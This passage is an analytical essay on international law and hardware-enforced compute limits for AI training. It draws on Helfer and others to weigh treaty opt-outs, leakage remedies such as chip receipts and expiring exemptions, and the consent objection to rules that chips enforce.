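How much harm one exemption does depends on the rule's purpose. Helfer uses game theory to distinguish several kinds of cooperation problem. Protecting the ozone layer depends on countries' combined contributions, so if a country responsible for one per cent of emissions opts out, about one per cent of the effort is lost. Airport security is closer to a "weakest link" problem, because hijackers look for the least protected airport, so everyone's safety depends on that airport.

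A compute limit meant to stop anyone from building a dangerous model resembles the airport case. A single opt-out would defeat the limit's purpose even if the other 59 of the 60 parties complied, because developers who wanted a higher limit would look for the most permissive state.

If the limit is meant to slow a race between rivals, the relevant game is the stag hunt, in which each player does best if everyone cooperates but should stop cooperating if another player does. Aarne and Petrie's model for testing whether an AI agreement would last depends on states being in this position. Here, too, a single exemption matters, because it gives every other state a reason to stop cooperating.

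Helfer's main example of binding everyone in such a situation is United Nations Security Council Resolution 1373. In September 2001, less than three weeks after the attacks on the United States, it required all member states to act against the financing of terrorism. The Council took the core rules from a treaty that had four ratifications at the time and 156 by April 2007. By early 2005, governments had reportedly frozen $147 million belonging to people and groups linked to al-Qaeda or the Taliban, although that figure may be inflated. Terrorist attacks continued, which led Helfer to doubt that the stag hunt fully described the problem. The comparison with AI is also politically limited, because few governments wanted to protect terrorist financing, whereas a compute limit would fall hardest on the countries with the most advanced AI industries.

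### Remedies for leakage

Three treaty rules limit the damage that an opt-out can do, and each has a possible equivalent on chips.

Under the Chicago Convention, no state can depart from the rules of flight over the high seas. The equivalent for AI would be any training run that crosses a border. The signed receipts that guarantee processors attach to their results could also record which limit each chip was applying. Chips under the lower limit would then block any run that had exceeded that limit, even if exempt chips had done most of the computation. This would confine the exemption to the exempt state's data centres, but foreign customers could still use them, because a chip's proof of its rough location doesn't identify who sent the job. To keep those customers out, the exempt state's government would have to make its cloud companies check who sent each job.

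SOLAS and the Chicago Convention also let other states stop trusting the certificates of a state that opts out. On chips, a finished model's receipt could serve as the certificate. Chips in states that had accepted the lower limit would not run a model whose receipt showed unlicensed training above that limit. Aarne and Petrie propose a related barrier, in which chips used for research would not share advanced models with chips that couldn't prove they had a recent enough ruleset. In the hypothetical example, the twelve objectors had 9 per cent of the world's compute, so a model trained under their exemption could run only on that compute and on older chips without guarantee processors.

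That would remove much of the commercial reason to move a training run. But customers abroad could still send questions to the model over the internet, and developers could train a smaller, lawful model on its answers. A government or criminal group that wanted the model for its own use would lose nothing. Refusing recognition works on shipowners because they need access to foreign ports, but a dangerous model may not need to leave the country that made it.

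The other remedy is an exemption that runs out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol can also limit an exemption to a quantity, as they did for American use of methyl bromide. A chip exemption could similarly license one run of up to 8 × 10^24 FLOP on a named cluster before the end of the year. The chips would enforce the parties' conditions directly, whereas an American court declined to enforce the conditions on methyl bromide. Developers would still have a reason to rush their largest runs before the deadline, but the total compute they could use under the exemption would be known in advance.

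The Montreal Protocol uses trade bans against states that do not join, and members that break its rules can lose benefits. Helfer cites Mauritania, which the other parties stripped of its developing-country status after it failed to comply. A chip treaty could use access to new chips in the same way, and that would probably be a stronger inducement.

None of these remedies fully closes the leak when the danger lies in the model's existence. The fallback to a baseline ruleset comes closest, because a state that refuses a change then has nothing to offer foreign developers. The fallback would suit a government that objected to an update on principle, for example because the update required chips to report to an international body, but it would be of little use to one that wanted to keep training large models. Governments of the second kind are the most likely to want an opt-out from a compute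 limit.

### The consent objection

If opt-outs from a compute limit do too much damage, states would have to accept limits they had voted against. International lawyers have long argued over whether a state can be bound in this way. According to Helfer, requiring consent for every obligation lets countries whose participation matters stay out. Letting a treaty body bind states without their consent covers more of them, but gives each more reason to break the rules.

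Jutta Brunnée, an environmental law scholar whom Helfer quotes, argues in her 2002 article *COPing with Consent* that conventional lawmaking is too slow to keep up with global environmental decline. She writes that conferences of the parties have become something like legislatures in their fields, a comparison that *Collective Decision-Making in International Governance* also makes. But her evidence shows that states have been cautious. Only a handful of environmental treaties let such a conference change important annexes without letting states opt out, and those treaties require consensus. Even the Montreal Protocol's parties, who may vote, have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so Helfer considers the procedure untested among states that are fundamentally divided.

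Krisch (2014) raises a different worry in *The Decay of Consent*. Krisch studied competition law, climate change and terrorist financing to see whether law was shifting towards rules that bind states without their consent. Krisch found that formal international law had kept much of its consensual character, but governments were increasingly bypassing it through informal arrangements and unilateral action, in which consent counted for less and powerful states often dominated.

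Chip rules could easily develop in the way Krisch describes. Aarne and Petrie expect that one of the earliest uses of such hardware may be checking claims about chips exported to distrusted countries, under export controls like those of the United States. An exporting government could then install rules on the chips before shipping them, and the buyer's country would have no vote, objection period or withdrawal clause. Even a treaty whose other members could sometimes outvote that country would give it more influence than it had as a customer.

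Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch, “The Decay of Consent”*, quote the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compared most states' consent to that of a computer user upgrading an operating system. He meant that these states accept terms they have no real power to refuse. The comparison would be almost literally true of countries that import flexHEG chips.

### Which replies still hold

The usual reply to the consent objection is that a state agreed to the procedure when it joined the treaty. The jurist Christian Tomuschat, whom Helfer cites, calls such advance consent "a pure legal fiction", because accepting a voting rule is different from accepting whatever the majority later decides. Helfer adds that international law has no police force, so a state that has joined a treaty can often still disobey it, which gives it some protection beyond its initial consent.

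If chips enforced a treaty's rules, a government that joined would be accepting rules that nobody had written yet, with little chance of disobeying them later. Its consent on joining would still justify changes it could foresee at the time, such as a lower number within a published range, but would be a weak justification for anything else.

Supporters of majority procedures also point to their limited scope, since major new commitments usually still need ratification. If a treaty body went beyond its powers, a state could dispute the decision and ignore it in the meantime. But a guarantee processor would install any rule whose file had enough signatures, even one beyond the body's powers. To enforce the limit on scope, designers would have to store it in a part of the chip that no update could alter. They could do that for a numerical range, but a ban on unfair rules would be much harder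 to define.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that governments could also write protections against abuse into national laws or even constitutions. These could forbid a government to sign certain rules. That would fully protect the country from those rules if every approver has to sign, but under k-of-n signing the other approvers could adopt a rule without that government's signature.

The last reply is that a state can always leave. Helfer doubts the value of this right even for ordinary treaties, because membership brings benefits that few states can give up, powerful countries apply pressure, and breaking a public commitment damages a government's reputation. It is hard to imagine a country leaving the World Trade Organization over one unfavourable ruling. But a government facing those pressures can still choose to leave. If chips enforced the rules and had no release mechanism, a country that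 imports its chips would have no such choice in practice, so the reply fails for that country. It holds in part for a country that can make its own chips, and it would hold for every country if the treaty included a release mechanism.

Unanimous signing answers the objection for the approvers, since no rule could change without their signatures. It doesn't protect smaller states that hold no key, which at least have a vote under the Montreal Protocol. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states share one signature. This would give them some influence as a group, though the other members could still outvote any one of them.

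Some of the scholars Helfer cites defend non-compliance as a safety valve for rules that came out of a flawed process. Enforcing rules through chips would prevent non-compliance with bad rules as well as good ones. But governments also use quiet non-compliance to evade rules they were right to adopt, and preventing this is a main reason to enforce rules through chips. A state falling behind in AI might gain more from knowing that its rivals couldn't abandon the rules than it would lose by being bound itself.

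It is uncertain whether enough governments would see it that way. Helfer argues that the prospect of being bound without consent discourages states from joining, and that negotiators have to compensate with larger benefits, weaker standards or procedural protections. If chips made it hard to refuse a rule later, governments would raise their objections before joining. They would likely demand a veto, a narrow range for the limit and a working release. Each would make the treaty easier to join, but would also make its rules harder to tighten or easier to escape.
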